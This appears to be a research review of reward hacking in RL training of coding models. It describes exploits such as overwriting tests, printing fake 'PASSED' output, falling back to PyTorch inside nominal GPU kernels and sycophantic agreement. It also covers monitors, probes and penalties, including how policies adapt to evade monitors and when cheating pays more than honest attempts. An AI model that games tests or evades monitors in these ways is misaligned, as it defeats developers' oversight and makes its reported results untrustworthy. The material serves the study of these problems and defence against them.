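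The six failed tests examined from a related run contained simple mistakes, such as a wrong import path or a check for the opposite of what the function should do. The sample is small and the model is no longer strong, so the rate could be much lower today. These defects are also easy to catch by running new tests on the reference patch and discarding any that fail.

Asking another language model whether a test works is much less reliable than running the test. Rajan used a model to judge whether each new test blocked its exploit. In the run without the reference check, the model rated 7 of 8 vulnerable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. The first version of Rajan's paper claimed that the method repaired 9 of 11 tasks. Gupta and Joshi repeat that claim, but the current version of the paper withdraws it. A later pipeline ran every test on both the reference patch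 and the wrong patch, and produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in another training collection.

A test can pass even this check and still reject other correct patches. The "empty input" test above would pass, because the reference patch uses those words. For the extra tests in their last training set, Zhang and colleagues kept a test only if it also accepted every passing patch they had sampled and not classed as wrong. The remaining tests caught about a quarter of the wrong patches in a sample from training.

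Adding them made no detectable difference to the trained model. Its score changed by −0.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and +1.1 on SWE-Bench Pro, well within the variation between runs. But the benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong patches, so a real improvement could have failed to show up in the scores.

### A training run with weak tests

A July 2026 experiment, reported in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), measured the effect of weak tests more directly. Zhang trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 short Python problems from MBPP, a common benchmark. One version was rewarded based on the original tests, about three per problem, and the other based on a separate suite of about 105 tests per problem. Everything else was the same. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the analysis before seeing the data.

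The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but on new problems the model trained with the stricter suite was only 0.20 points ahead. The estimated upper limit of its advantage was 0.75 points, half the margin Zhang had set in advance as large enough to matter. The stricter suite also scored the answers to the new problems, which should, if anything, have favoured the model trained with it. Results for two other small models also fell below the margin.

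Most of the wrong programs that earned reward were real attempts to solve the problem but had bugs. The untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs. Their share did not grow during training, even when Zhang trained the model for twice as long, so the policy did not learn to game the tests.

Zhang inspected all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the stricter suite's extra tests and confirmed real bugs in only 47.6%. Many of the others may have been acceptable. If so, the stricter suite was rejecting good programs, which could have offset part of its benefit.

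The result does not mean that weak tests are generally safe. Exploits spread much further in Wong and colleagues' environment, where the policy could overwrite the tests. Larger models may also find gaps that a 1.5-billion-parameter model misses. Zhang and colleagues mention that the Arctic-SWE project reported better results after strengthening the tests for 4,889 tasks, although it trained only one model per condition. Stricter tests seem most worthwhile when a policy can find an exploit and repeat it. If the problem is occasional bugs that happen to pass, stricter tests may remove too little bad reward to justify rejecting many correct programs.

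### Closing the routes around the task

Developers can also stop some exploits by removing leaked solutions, which doesn't change what counts as a correct program. During work on SWE-Bench Pro, a frontier model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it had apparently solved. According to Dan and colleagues, only 237 of those successes remained when GitHub was blocked. They deleted the project history that contained the fixes and cut off all network access except the connection to the model.

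They also changed where grading takes place. The original grading program ran the tests in the same environment the model had just used, so a model could replace Python with a script that printed "PASSED". The new version copies only the patch into a clean environment and runs the tests there. Neither measure penalises an unusual but correct patch, but they can still cause problems for honest work because some programs need to download other software. The reviewers had to add details to five descriptions, such as the lack of a network connection or an exact software version, and supply one missing package during grading.

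Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a family of large open models, lists a "multi-layer defense against reward hacking" among the measures that kept training stable. The developers also used software agents to compare the solutions in each group, so two programs that pass the same tests can earn different rewards. This can separate a sound solution from a flawed one without adding a strict test. But a mistaken comparison can lower the reward of good work, and grading took 12.7% of the computation for the largest model.

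Another option is to restrict access to the tests. Coding agents exploit tests they can pass only by cheating. Zhang and colleagues cite ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests conflict with the task description, so a model that follows the description fails. Hiding the grading code seems to make exploits harder to find. When Rajan attacked two recent sets of command-line tasks, the attacks succeeded on only 2 of 62 tasks and 1 of 67, and in each case the attacking model had read the grading code.

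Secrecy makes over-specified tests more harmful, however. A policy that cannot read the test for `average([])` has to guess that its error message must include "empty input". The developer can keep the test hidden and still give every correct solution a fair chance by adding the missing requirement to the task description. Zhang and colleagues found that one added sentence raised the model's successes on a task from zero to seven out of eight. On average, successes on repaired tasks rose by 2.1 out of eight. But only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed the researchers' checks, which included a search for hints that gave away the solution.

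## Banned shortcuts in GPU code generation

A GPU is a chip that performs thousands of calculations at once, and a kernel is a program that runs on it. Most AI developers build neural networks in PyTorch, a software library with a ready-made kernel for each common operation. A custom kernel can be faster, often because it fuses several operations into one, so the chip doesn't have to write each intermediate result to memory and read it back. Programmers write these kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's language for its own chips, or in Triton, a simpler language based on Python. Few people can write good kernels, so several projects have trained language models to do it.

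Much of this work uses KernelBench, a 2025 benchmark of 250 tasks. Each task provides a short PyTorch program, called the reference, and requires a replacement that gives the same output faster. The first 100 tasks cover single operations, the next 100 sequences of operations, and the last 50 whole networks. The policy sees the reference in its prompt, whereas it never sees the answer key to a mathematics problem. Since the reference always gives the right output, the easiest way to pass the correctness check is to run it.

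### What the reward measures

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, to write CUDA kernels. They scored each kernel with this formula:

S = 0.3 × C + C × (reference time / kernel time)

C is 1 if the kernel's output matches the reference's output on random inputs, and 0 otherwise. A correct kernel that runs twice as fast as the reference scores 2.3, and a correct one that takes twice as long scores 0.8. A plain copy of the reference runs at the same speed and scores 1.3. A policy that is still learning can therefore score higher by copying the reference than by writing a correct but slower kernel.

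GRPO can make this worse. If the policy samples 16 programs for a hard task and only one, a copy, earns any reward, the copy's advantage is +3.87 however small the reward. Baronio and colleagues blame this effect for frequent cheating by a 7-billion-parameter model in their early experiments. One of their remedies, starting from the stronger QwQ-32B, does not reject any honest work.

The correctness check can also reject legitimate kernels. A fast kernel often has to add numbers in a different order, which can change the last digits because computers round decimal numbers. Graders allow for this with a tolerance, but the tolerance varies. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, accept errors below 0.001. Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive AI-Led Development of Frontier Industrial Coding Model*, use a tolerance of 0.01 when they test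 iCoder-27B, an open model for GPU kernels and hardware design. A kernel with an error of 0.005 could fail the first check and pass the second.

### Earning the reward without writing a useful kernel

The simplest exploit is to call the existing library. The policy can copy the reference or define a class that inherits everything from it. It can also write a broken kernel inside a `try` statement that falls back to the PyTorch version when the kernel fails. Tehrani and colleagues found a variant they call "ghost optimization", in which the program contains a real kernel but an always-true condition sends every input to PyTorch.

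Other exploits add a kernel that contributes nothing. PyTorch computes the result, and then a kernel copies it, adds zero to it or multiplies it by one. Some programs run a kernel and discard its output, and others define one and never call it.

A policy can also exploit the way its code is measured. *DR. KERNEL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows a program that skipped the real computation whenever PyTorch was in its default mode, which inflated the measured speedup. Baronio and colleagues found a bug in KernelBench's grading program, which ran the reference first and could then let the new kernel reuse the memory that held the reference's output. A kernel that computed only part of the answer would pass because the rest was already in memory. They fixed this by running the new kernel first, which does not affect kernels that compute the full answer.

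Programs that do only part of the job are harder to classify. Many KernelBench tasks combine one slow operation, such as a convolution, with several fast ones. A policy may fuse the fast operations and leave the convolution to PyTorch. Baronio and colleagues treat this as reward hacking. Liu and colleagues call the trivial cases "lazy optimization" and discuss them separately from hacking. KernelBench permits partial replacement, which can produce a real speedup.

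### Banning words

Baronio and colleagues gave zero reward to any program that contained certain text. Each ban followed from an exploit they had seen:

| Banned text | Exploit it was meant to stop |
|---|---|
| `torch.nn` or `torch.nn.functional` | Calling PyTorch's own operations |
| `try` or `except` | Falling back to PyTorch when the kernel fails |
| `pass` | Inheriting the reference program unchanged |

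The word `pass` is a Python statement that does nothing, which is useful for an otherwise empty class. But programmers also use "pass" for one trip through the data. This (invented) CUDA kernel subtracts the average of each row from every number in the row:

```c
__global__ void centre_rows(const float* x, float* out, int rows, int n) {
    int r = blockIdx.x * blockDim.x + threadIdx.x;  // one thread per row
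    if (r >= rows) return;
    float sum = 0;
    // First pass: add up the row.
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) sum += x[r * n + i];
    // Second pass: subtract the average.
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) out[r * n + i] = x[r * n + i] - sum / n;
}
```

The kernel does all the computation itself, without calling PyTorch. A simple text search would still give it zero because two of its comments contain the word "pass". A search for `try` would also reject code with a variable named `entry`. Checking only for actual `pass` and `try` statements would avoid both mistakes, but it would still reject a legitimate program that used `try` to handle an error.

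The paper does not specify how the search works, but the ban on `torch.nn` must have been narrower than described. The prompt allows the parts of `torch.nn` that store and initialise a network's parameters, and its example program imports the module. So does the best kernel shown in the paper, which runs 1.93 times as fast as the reference. Elsewhere the paper calls the rule a ban on PyTorch's functional operators, which is probably closer to what the researchers ran.

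Even the narrower ban excludes some good solutions. Liu and colleagues show a program in which the model's own kernels account for 86% of the GPU time and PyTorch handles one remaining convolution. Their model's Triton convolutions could not match Nvidia's highly optimised library. The *Kevin* rule would give this program zero. That would be consistent with the *Kevin* prompt, which tells the policy to replace PyTorch's operations, but it would be wrong under KernelBench's rules.

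Baronio and colleagues did not count the legitimate kernels that their bans rejected, and they report no training run without the bans for comparison. The trained model solved 82% of 100 new tasks, up from 56%, when it had 16 attempts with eight rounds of revision each. The bans did not prevent learning, but the harm from rejecting legitimate kernels could be anywhere from negligible to substantial.

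The training method probably reduced the effect of some of the filters' mistakes. The policy revised each kernel over four turns, and each turn's reward included 40% of the next turn's score, 16% of the one after that, and so on. If a filter wrongly rejects a kernel in the first turn and an acceptable version scores 1.5 in the second, the first turn still gets a reward of at least 0.6.

### Checking whether a kernel ran

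A model can easily satisfy a rule that requires certain text without doing the task. An earlier project, AutoTriton, gave zero reward to programs without `@triton.jit`, the label that marks a Triton kernel. The model could pass this check by writing a labelled kernel and never calling it. When Liu and colleagues tested AutoTriton's released model, about 10% of its programs for KernelBench's single-operation tasks were still exploits.

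Liu and colleagues instead record which Triton kernels start when the program runs. They run each program in PyTorch's training and evaluation modes, and mark it as incorrect if no Triton kernel runs in either. Comments and variable names therefore don't affect the result, and a program can still leave some operations to PyTorch. Training stopped improving after about 50 steps without the check. When the check was used, the share of exploits on the sequence tasks fell from about 20% to 3% during training. The true share may be higher than 3%, because that figure excludes exploits the check cannot detect.

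A kernel that only copies PyTorch's result still passes the run-time test, because it does run. The test accepts more legitimate programs than the word bans do, but it also accepts some exploits that the bans would catch.

Tehrani and colleagues check the code without running it. Their program starts where execution begins, follows every name in the code, and gives zero reward if it never reaches a kernel. This catches a forgotten kernel but not a ghost optimization, because the unused kernel's name still appears in the code. As a second filter, GPT-5 judges whether the code uses any of six known exploits. It can also label exploits that are not on the list, which lets it catch new tricks but gives it more freedom to flag unusual but legitimate code.

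They also removed tasks where the filter could not have distinguished a clever optimisation from an exploit. Some original KernelBench tasks have outputs that are always the same, or include operations that don't affect the output. A program that skips the useless work is much faster and still gives the right answer. Whether that counts as an optimisation or an exploit depends on what the task was meant to test. Removing these tasks avoids having to decide, and penalises neither.

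### Screening out trivial kernels

A program can pass the run-time check with a kernel that has almost no effect on speed. In one example from Liu and colleagues, the model's kernel took up 0.014% of the GPU time and PyTorch did the rest. They discouraged this in two ways. They added the kernel's share of GPU time to the reward, and they used the same share to decide which programs to drop from the update:

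probability of keeping a program = (share − 0.3) / 0.1, limited to between 0 and 1

The filter drops every program whose kernels account for less than 30% of the GPU time and keeps every program above 40%. A program at 35% has an even chance of being kept.

This formula can favour slow kernels, because making a kernel faster reduces its share of the time. Suppose a reference takes 100 milliseconds, 60 for a convolution and 40 for everything else. The table compares two programs that leave the convolution to PyTorch and replace the rest with a single kernel:

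| Time for the new kernel | Total time | Speedup | Kernel's share | Chance of being kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 ms | 95 ms | 1.05 | 37% | 68% |
| 10 ms | 70 ms | 1.43 | 14% | 0% |

The filter always screens out the much better program, so the policy learns nothing from it. Liu and colleagues do not report how often this happens. Together, the two measures substantially increased the share of kernels that ran at least 1.2 times as fast as the reference, so the losses did not outweigh the benefits.

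They also tried a hard cut-off that kept every program above 30%, which did worse than the gradual version. According to the formula, the gradual version is stricter, because it drops everything the hard cut-off drops and also some programs between 30% and 40%. This contradicts their explanation that the gradual version retains some weaker programs that would otherwise be lost, and the comparison does not support a more lenient filter.

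A tougher speed baseline can discourage trivial kernels without filtering anything out. PyTorch has a compiler that fuses many operations automatically, and small changes rarely beat the compiled program. When Liu and colleagues switched to this baseline, the share of their 14-billion-parameter model's programs that were correct and at least as fast as the baseline fell from 49.2% to 23.5% on the sequence tasks. They used it only for testing, but Tehrani and colleagues use it for the training reward.

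### One ban for every task

An AI agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, made most of the experimental decisions in training iCoder-27B, within limits the researchers set. The first version of the reward accepted any program that gave the right output and contained a Triton kernel. iCoder-27B soon learned to call PyTorch from inside a nominal kernel, or to run a kernel that only copied numbers.

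The agent responded with three gates that checked whether a kernel had run, whether it did more than copy its input, and whether the program had delegated the work to PyTorch. These gates are vetoes, which developers also use in writing and image generation.

The delegation gate initially applied to every task, but the training data contained two kinds of task. Some required the policy to write the whole operation in Triton. Others followed KernelBench, which allows a program to replace some operations and leave the rest to PyTorch. The gate therefore rejected valid KernelBench solutions with real speedups. The agent fixed this by applying the gate only to tasks that prohibit delegation.

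The reward for GPU tasks has five levels:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct and more than 1.05 times as fast as the reference | 1.0 |
| Correct | 0.5 |
| Compiles but gives the wrong output | 0.2 |
| Does not compile | 0.05 |
| Fails a gate | 0 |

A valid, fast solution that the gate wrongly rejects therefore scores less than code that does not compile. Yang and colleagues give exploits the lowest score because even a reduced reward could encourage them when the policy's other attempts score lower. This is a good reason to score real exploits at zero, but it also means that wrongly rejected solutions receive the largest penalty the reward scale allows.

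For example, a group might contain eight programs for one KernelBench task, two at each of the first four levels. Both fast programs leave a convolution to PyTorch. The table shows their advantages with and without the mistaken gate. It uses iCoder's version of the GRPO formula, which divides by one less than the number of programs when computing the standard deviation.

| Programs (two of each) | Advantage when judged correctly | Advantage when the gate rejects the fast programs |
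|---|---|---|
| Correct and fast | +1.45 | −0.90 |
| Correct but no faster | +0.16 | +1.50 |
| Compiles but wrong | −0.61 | +0.06 |
| Does not compile | −1.00 | −0.66 |

With the mistaken gate, the update lowers the probability of the two best programs the most and slightly raises the probability of the two that give wrong answers. Because the gate always rejects partial replacement, the policy would learn to avoid it even where it is the fastest option.

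Narrowing the gate also lets a program earn 0.5 on KernelBench tasks by replacing one trivial operation and leaving everything else to PyTorch, as long as the result is correct. An ambitious kernel with a small bug earns only 0.2. The speed requirement reduces this problem, because a trivial change will rarely make the program fast enough to earn the top reward.

Yang and colleagues do not report how many valid solutions the original gate rejected, nor do Baronio and colleagues or Liu and colleagues for their filters. iCoder's success rate on KernelBench rose by 26 points during reinforcement learning, but without a matching run with the broader gate, we cannot tell how much the correction contributed.

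The good programs that iCoder's gates rejected would have been fairly easy to count. The verifier records correctness, speed and signs of an exploit separately, and the training code combines them into a reward afterwards. A developer could list the programs that were correct and fast but failed a gate, then check a sample against the rules of each task. With the word bans in *Kevin*, the developer would first have to run the rejected programs to find out which worked.

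### When the grading system fails

Sometimes a good program receives no reward because the grading system breaks before scoring it. A GPU may fail, a compiler may crash or a request may get lost. In iCoder's hardware design tasks, one test program tried to open a missing file before it reached the policy's code. Another set of tests needed a particular version of a simulator, and other versions supported different language features.

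Scoring these grader failures as zero is also wrongful rejection. The policy may have written a perfect program, but the update treats it as one of the worst in the group. If the fault affects only one type of task, the policy gets less reward for that type however well it performs. A developer reading the scores could easily mistake the grader's fault for a weakness in the model.

iCoder's training code has a separate "unjudged" label for these cases. It retries the test and, if there is still no verdict, records a score of −1. This number is only a marker, and the code screens the program out of the update. If a group has fewer than two judged programs, it produces no update.

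In the eight-program example, suppose a GPU fault prevents the grader from testing the two fast programs. Each treatment has a different effect on the group:

| Treatment of the two untested programs | Untested programs | Correct but no faster | Compiles but wrong | Does not compile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score them 0 | −0.90 | +1.50 | +0.06 | −0.66 |
| Treat −1 as a real score | −1.55 | +0.93 | +0.43 | +0.19 |
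| Give them the average of the others | 0 | +1.44 | −0.29 | −1.15 |
| Leave them out | no contribution | +1.22 | −0.24 | −0.98 |

Using −1 as an ordinary reward would encourage code that does not compile. Giving the untested programs the average score makes the group's scores look less varied than they are, which exaggerates the other programs' advantages by about 18%. Leaving the untested programs out avoids both problems.

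A policy could exploit the "unjudged" label by crashing the grader whenever its code is likely to fail, because an unjudged program has no effect on the update while a bad one has a negative advantage. Yang and colleagues prevent this by applying the label only for a fixed list of system faults, reported through a channel that the policy's code cannot write to. Any other failure counts against the program, so a legitimate program can still lose its reward if it meets a fault that isn't on the list.

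## Monitors that penalise cheating during training

Each gate on iCoder-27B checked for one known trick. A monitor is meant to recognise cheating more generally, which is useful when a developer does not know what the policy will try. Wong and colleagues tested monitors in two studies of the same programming environment. *Steering RL Training* (December 2025) trained the policy three times under each condition, for 200 steps per run. Their 2026 paper used ten runs of 400 steps, and its conclusions were less encouraging.

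### Learning to overwrite the tests

The environment has 992 training problems of medium or hard difficulty from LeetCode, a website for practising programming. Qwen3-4B starts with a success rate of about 20% on them. A program can use the loophole described earlier to escape the real tests by defining its own run_tests(). The prompt contains no hint of this.

Before training, Qwen3-4B tried to exploit the loophole in only 0.09% of its answers. In the first study, it found the loophole after 80 to 100 steps, and by the end about 79% of its answers to new problems were exploits. Another 14% solved the problem but still overwrote the tests, so the model had come to do this even when it gained nothing. In a comment on the project's Manifund funding page, *Mitigating Reward Hacking Through RL Training Interventions*, Michael Clark, an outside user of the code, confirms that the result replicates.

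The comparison model, trained on the same problems with the loophole closed, is a baseline for how much programming the policy could have learned from them.

### The monitors

The ground-truth monitor runs the real tests separately and flags any program that passes its own run_tests() but fails the real ones. It is only a research tool, since a developer who had the real tests could use them as the reward. The researchers simulated less accurate monitors by randomly flipping some of its verdicts, so that it was right only 90% or 70% of the time. These errors follow no pattern that a policy could learn.

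The other two monitors would be usable in practice. One is a probe on the policy's internal activations. In the first study, the researchers trained it on examples of test tampering. In the second, they trained their standard probe only on examples of deception in unrelated tasks, which is closer to the situation of a developer who does not yet know the exploit.

The last monitor is a language-model judge that looks for attempts to manipulate the evaluation. The researchers used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 in the first study and Qwen3-235B, a larger model from the same family as the policy, in the second. The second judge's instructions describe the grading process but don't mention the loophole.

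### Penalties compared with screening

In the first study, a penalty based on the ground-truth monitor kept exploits at about 0%, and screening kept them at 0.9%. Both policies solved more problems than the exploit-free baseline. The researchers did not expect this and suggest that something like test tampering may occur even when the loophole is closed.

The policy learned less when the monitor was less accurate. The correlation between a monitor's accuracy and the policy's final performance was 0.83 for screening and 0.75 for penalties, where 1 would be a perfect relationship. At the same accuracy, screening reduced performance by about 2.3 points less than penalties did (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). But screening was worse at stopping exploits, which rose above 20% of answers in four screening runs and only one penalty run.

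The researchers attribute the difference in performance to how GRPO assigns credit. Each rollout has a single advantage, which applies to the whole text. If a monitor wrongly flags a correct program, the penalty also discourages the sound algorithm inside it. Screening out flagged rollouts avoids this but shrinks the batch. In one run, the monitor screened out more than half of the rollouts, so the few exploits it missed had much more influence on the update.

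Screening also does not discourage the behaviour behind an exploit. In the second study, exploits took over in four of ten runs even though the researchers screened with the ground-truth monitor. That monitor removed every exploit and, by the definition used here, never rejected a genuine output. But it let through programs that solved the problem and also overwrote the tests, and these earned full reward. The policy kept learning to overwrite tests, which made it easy to cheat on problems it could not solve.

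Wong and colleagues combine screening with a sensitive monitor that flags many rollouts besides actual exploits. Some wrongful rejections may be worthwhile if the rejected solutions contain a habit that leads to cheating.

### Less protection over longer training

In the second study, most runs with a standard probe or judge penalty still ended in exploits, and the policy learned little programming. The policy trained with the judge finished slightly above its performance before training, and the policy trained with the probe finished slightly below it. Both were well behind the exploit-free baseline.

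Monitors with random errors and an accuracy of 70% or 90% matched or beat real monitors of similar or higher accuracy, both in stopping exploits and in final performance. Wong and colleagues conclude that the pattern of a monitor's errors matters more than how many it makes before training. A policy can adapt to a monitor's systematic weaknesses, which makes the monitor less accurate as training continues. In three runs, the accuracy of the Qwen3-235B judge fell by 43%.

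A comparison of two judges also shows that a test on examples collected in advance can miss differences that matter in training. On such a test, Qwen3-235B and the more capable GLM 5.1 each caught about 67% of exploits and wrongly flagged about 4% of other programs. But the policy trained with Qwen3-235B as the judge solved 12.7% of new problems, while the one trained with GLM 5.1 solved 19.4%.

This may still be consistent with the strong correlation between accuracy and performance in the first study. That study appears to have measured accuracy on rollouts from the training runs themselves, so its figures already included any decline during training.

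The probe also did much better in the first study, where its penalty stopped exploits in all three runs. The difference in the probe's training data probably explains much of this. In the second study, when Wong and colleagues trained a probe on exploits from the same environment, it again suppressed cheating, although the policy still adapted to it in runs with new random seeds. To build that probe, they first had to let the policy cheat in three runs and collect the exploits.

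### When cheating earns more than trying

Even without any adaptation, a monitor may leave the policy with a reason to cheat. Wong and colleagues compare the average reward for cheating with the average reward for an honest attempt. The table applies the rewards given earlier (3.0 for passing the tests, 0.5 for compiling) and the standard penalty of 3.0 to a monitor with random errors that is right 90% of the time:

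| Outcome | Reward if not flagged | Reward if flagged | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy cheats | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| Policy tries and succeeds | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.20 |
| Policy tries and fails | 0.5 | −2.5 | 0.20 |

When exploits usually start to increase rapidly, the policy succeeds in about 35% of its honest attempts. An honest attempt therefore earns an average of 0.35 × 3.20 + 0.65 × 0.20 = 1.25, compared with 0.80 for cheating. The researchers say the monitor wrongly flags 10% of correct attempts, but the average is 1.25 only if it also flags 10% of failed attempts. If it flagged no failed attempts, the average would be about 1.45.

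At a success rate of 20%, the two choices earn the same. That is roughly where Qwen3-4B starts, so even a 90%-accurate monitor gives it little reason at first to prefer honest work. The same calculation works for any monitor. If q is the success rate of honest attempts and w is the penalty divided by 3.0, trying earns more when:

q > 1 − wJ

Here J is the monitor's Youden index. The next table gives the break-even success rate for four monitors with the standard penalty (w = 1), using their error rates before training:

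| Monitor | Filter recall | Wrongful flags | J | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B judge | 67% | 3.5% | 0.64 | 36% |
| Probe trained on deception | 51% | 9.6% | 0.41 | 59% |
| Random errors, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 0.40 | 60% |

At a success rate of 35%, cheating yields more reward than not cheating under the probe, and almost the same reward under the judge. This could partly explain why the real monitors failed, but it cannot be the full explanation, because the 70%-accurate monitor has the highest break-even rate in the table and still did at least as well as the real ones.

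An average over all problems also hides the difference between easy and hard ones. GRPO compares rollouts for the same problem, so training can favour cheating on a problem the policy almost never solves, even if honest work gets more reward overall. Easier problems should therefore reduce cheating. When Wong and colleagues replaced the training set with problems the policy already solved 49% of the time, exploits took over in 60% of unmonitored runs, down from 100%, and appeared about 70 steps later. Extending the runs to 800 steps made little difference, so the easier problems had prevented some of the cheating rather than just delaying it.

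### Raising or lowering the penalty

A larger penalty lowers the break-even success rate. With a penalty of 6.0, trying has a higher expected reward than cheating at any success rate if the monitor's J is above 0.5. But a correct program that is wrongly flagged then scores below an ordinary failure, as in the eight-rollout example, so the monitor's mistakes can dominate the update.

In the second study, stronger monitor signals reduced exploits. But when the researchers doubled the penalty and scaled it by the monitor's score, the policy collapsed in 40% of runs and stopped producing correct answers. In one collapsed run they examined, almost all the flagged programs contained no exploit. A scaled penalty also lowers the reward for most programs, including those whose monitor scores indicate only slight suspicion.

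Halving the penalty did not help either, as cheating did not fall at all. For the probe, the lighter penalty raised the break-even success rate to about 79%, far above what the policy could achieve. Exploits still increased reward after the penalty, so the policy could gain from them without adapting to the monitor.

### Agreeing with a patient who is right

It is at least clear what tampering looks like in the programming task, but the second study includes a medical chat task in which an exploit and a good answer can look alike. The questions come from patients on an online forum, and each has a reference answer from a physician. The researchers add a suggestion, written as if by the patient, that is correct half the time. For a question about habits that damage teeth, the correct suggestion is that smoking and nail biting do harm, and the incorrect one is that smoking strengthens the gums.

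A response earns 1.0 if it is consistent with the physician's answer, and 0.5 if it is wrong but agrees with the patient. The 0.5 reward imitates a judge that favours pleasing answers. A model can exploit this by agreeing with a patient who is wrong, which AI researchers call sycophancy.

Suppose a monitor penalises every response that agrees with the patient, and the penalty is 1.0, the same as the reward for a correct answer. Real monitors flag only some of these responses, but the extreme case makes the problem clear:

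| Patient's suggestion | Response | Reward without monitor | Reward with penalty on agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Agrees and is right | 1.0 | 0 |
| Correct | Disagrees and is wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Incorrect | Agrees and is wrong | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Incorrect | Disagrees and is right | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Penalising agreement with the patient works when the patient is wrong, but when the patient is right, it removes all the reward for a correct answer, so the policy has no incentive to give one. With a larger penalty, the policy would get more reward for contradicting a patient who is right. The monitor can avoid this only if it can tell whether the patient's suggestion is medically correct.

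The monitors in the study were not very good at telling sycophantic responses from innocent ones. The probe gave the sycophantic response the higher score in only 65% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. At its original threshold, it caught 18% of exploits and wrongly flagged 10% of other responses. When Wong and colleagues lowered the threshold, it caught 75% of exploits but wrongly flagged 48% of other responses. They do not report how many of those wrongly flagged responses agreed with a patient who was right.

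Training worked surprisingly well with a monitor that rejected almost half of innocent responses. The researchers also switched from penalties to screening and replaced the hardest questions with easier ones. Together, these changes cut the exploit rate by 22.4 points compared with the unmonitored policy and lowered performance by 1.2 points. A stronger judge, also set to flag more responses, cut exploits by 23.2 points with no loss of performance.

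However, the performance test contains no suggestions from patients. It measures medical knowledge, so it would not detect that a policy had become reluctant to agree with patients who were right. A better test would give the policy only correct suggestions and count how often it rejected them.

### Later results and softer claims

In the third environment of the 2026 paper, the policy writes short biographies and the reward gives too much weight to the number of facts, so the policy learns to invent them. A monitor has to distinguish rich detail from fabrication. The improved judge cut exploits by 86.2 points, but the reference text supported only 32% of the claims in the resulting biographies, compared with 49% for the exploit-free baseline and 11% without a monitor. The improved probe cut exploits by only 9 points.

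The researchers' claims have become more cautious as they have added experiments. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, an intermediate version with two environments, reports that the best methods performed about as well as exploit-free training. An earlier abstract by Wong and colleagues for the three-environment study claimed that better monitors cut exploit rates from 70–100% to zero. The current paper claims that only some of the methods returned exploit rates to their levels before training, and acknowledges that none fully stopped exploits without reducing performance.

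### Penalties when detection is exact

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested penalties for cheating in an environment where cheating can be detected exactly. The policy plays an arithmetic game in which it must combine a set of numbers to reach a target. It receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and returns edited versions of both. It can therefore earn the reward by finding a correct expression, changing the target or rewriting the test so that it always passes.

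The training code can check the original problem with little compute, so the penalty applies only to real exploits. A correct solution earns 1, a failure earns 0, and an exploit earns 1 − p. The researchers set p to 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. Even with the largest penalty, an exploit earns 0.25, which is more than the model gets for failing without cheating.

They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after fine-tuning it on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2% of those solutions were exploits, which remained because the filter kept every solution that passed the test. The model learned to cheat during reinforcement learning only if it had been fine-tuned on these solutions first, in which case over 96% of its answers in the final evaluation were exploits.

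All the countermeasures that Khalifa and colleagues tried brought exploits below 20%, but their effects on true reward were very different:

| Countermeasure | True reward during training |
|---|---|
| Strict instruction not to tamper | Fell to zero |
| Milder instruction not to tamper | Settled near 40% |
| Inoculation prompting | Fell early, then partly recovered |
| Penalty on exploits | Recovered and continued to improve |
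| No exploits in the fine-tuning data | Reached about 78%, the highest |

The penalties preserved honest performance much better than the instructions did and also reduced cheating on other programming tasks. The exploit rate on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python problems, fell from 38% to 15% as the penalty increased. These rates cover only solutions that passed the visible tests, and a language model judged which ones had cheated.

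This experiment supports penalties under the best possible conditions, because the filter never rejects a correct solution. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that a developer without access to the true reward could compare the submitted files with the originals and penalise tampering. This would catch every exploit in this environment, but it could also flag a correct solution if the policy had made a harmless change to the test file, such as adding a comment. The experiment's formula would give that solution full reward.

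Cleaning the fine-tuning data achieved the best result without any monitor during reinforcement learning. It requires an accurate check of every example, but only once. A mistaken rejection at this stage removes only one example from a large collection.

### Asking the policy to cheat

Inoculation prompting, one of the methods in the table, tries to control what the policy learns from exploits without detecting them. During training, the developer prompts the policy to use the loophole or describes doing so as acceptable, then removes this instruction before using the model. The developer hopes the policy will associate cheating with the instruction and behave honestly without it. Because the method uses no monitor, correct answers can't lose their reward by being wrongly flagged.

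In Countdown-Code, the policy cheated in almost all its answers during training but in almost none after the instruction was removed. True reward still suffered, probably because a policy that spends training on exploits gets less practice at the real task.

The results in *Steering RL Training* were much less consistent. Some runs ended with few exploits, while in others the model ended up using the loophole almost every time. The prompt that best prevented exploits also reduced programming performance the most. Inoculation therefore avoids the monitor's mistakes but can similarly reduce performance.

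### Selecting honest solutions for further training

Some exploits leave little trace in the text. A policy might find the answer to a mathematics problem hidden in the prompt, then write plausible reasoning that appears to lead to it. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRIFT, a detector for such cases. GRIFT calculates how training on each response would change a small set of added parameters, then compresses the result into a short list of numbers called a fingerprint.

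An algorithm then sorts the fingerprints into two groups. A strong language model inspects 16 typical responses from each group and decides which group contains the exploits. The method scores every response by its distance from the centres of the two groups. It assumes that honest reasoning and cheating affect the model's parameters differently even when the text looks similar.

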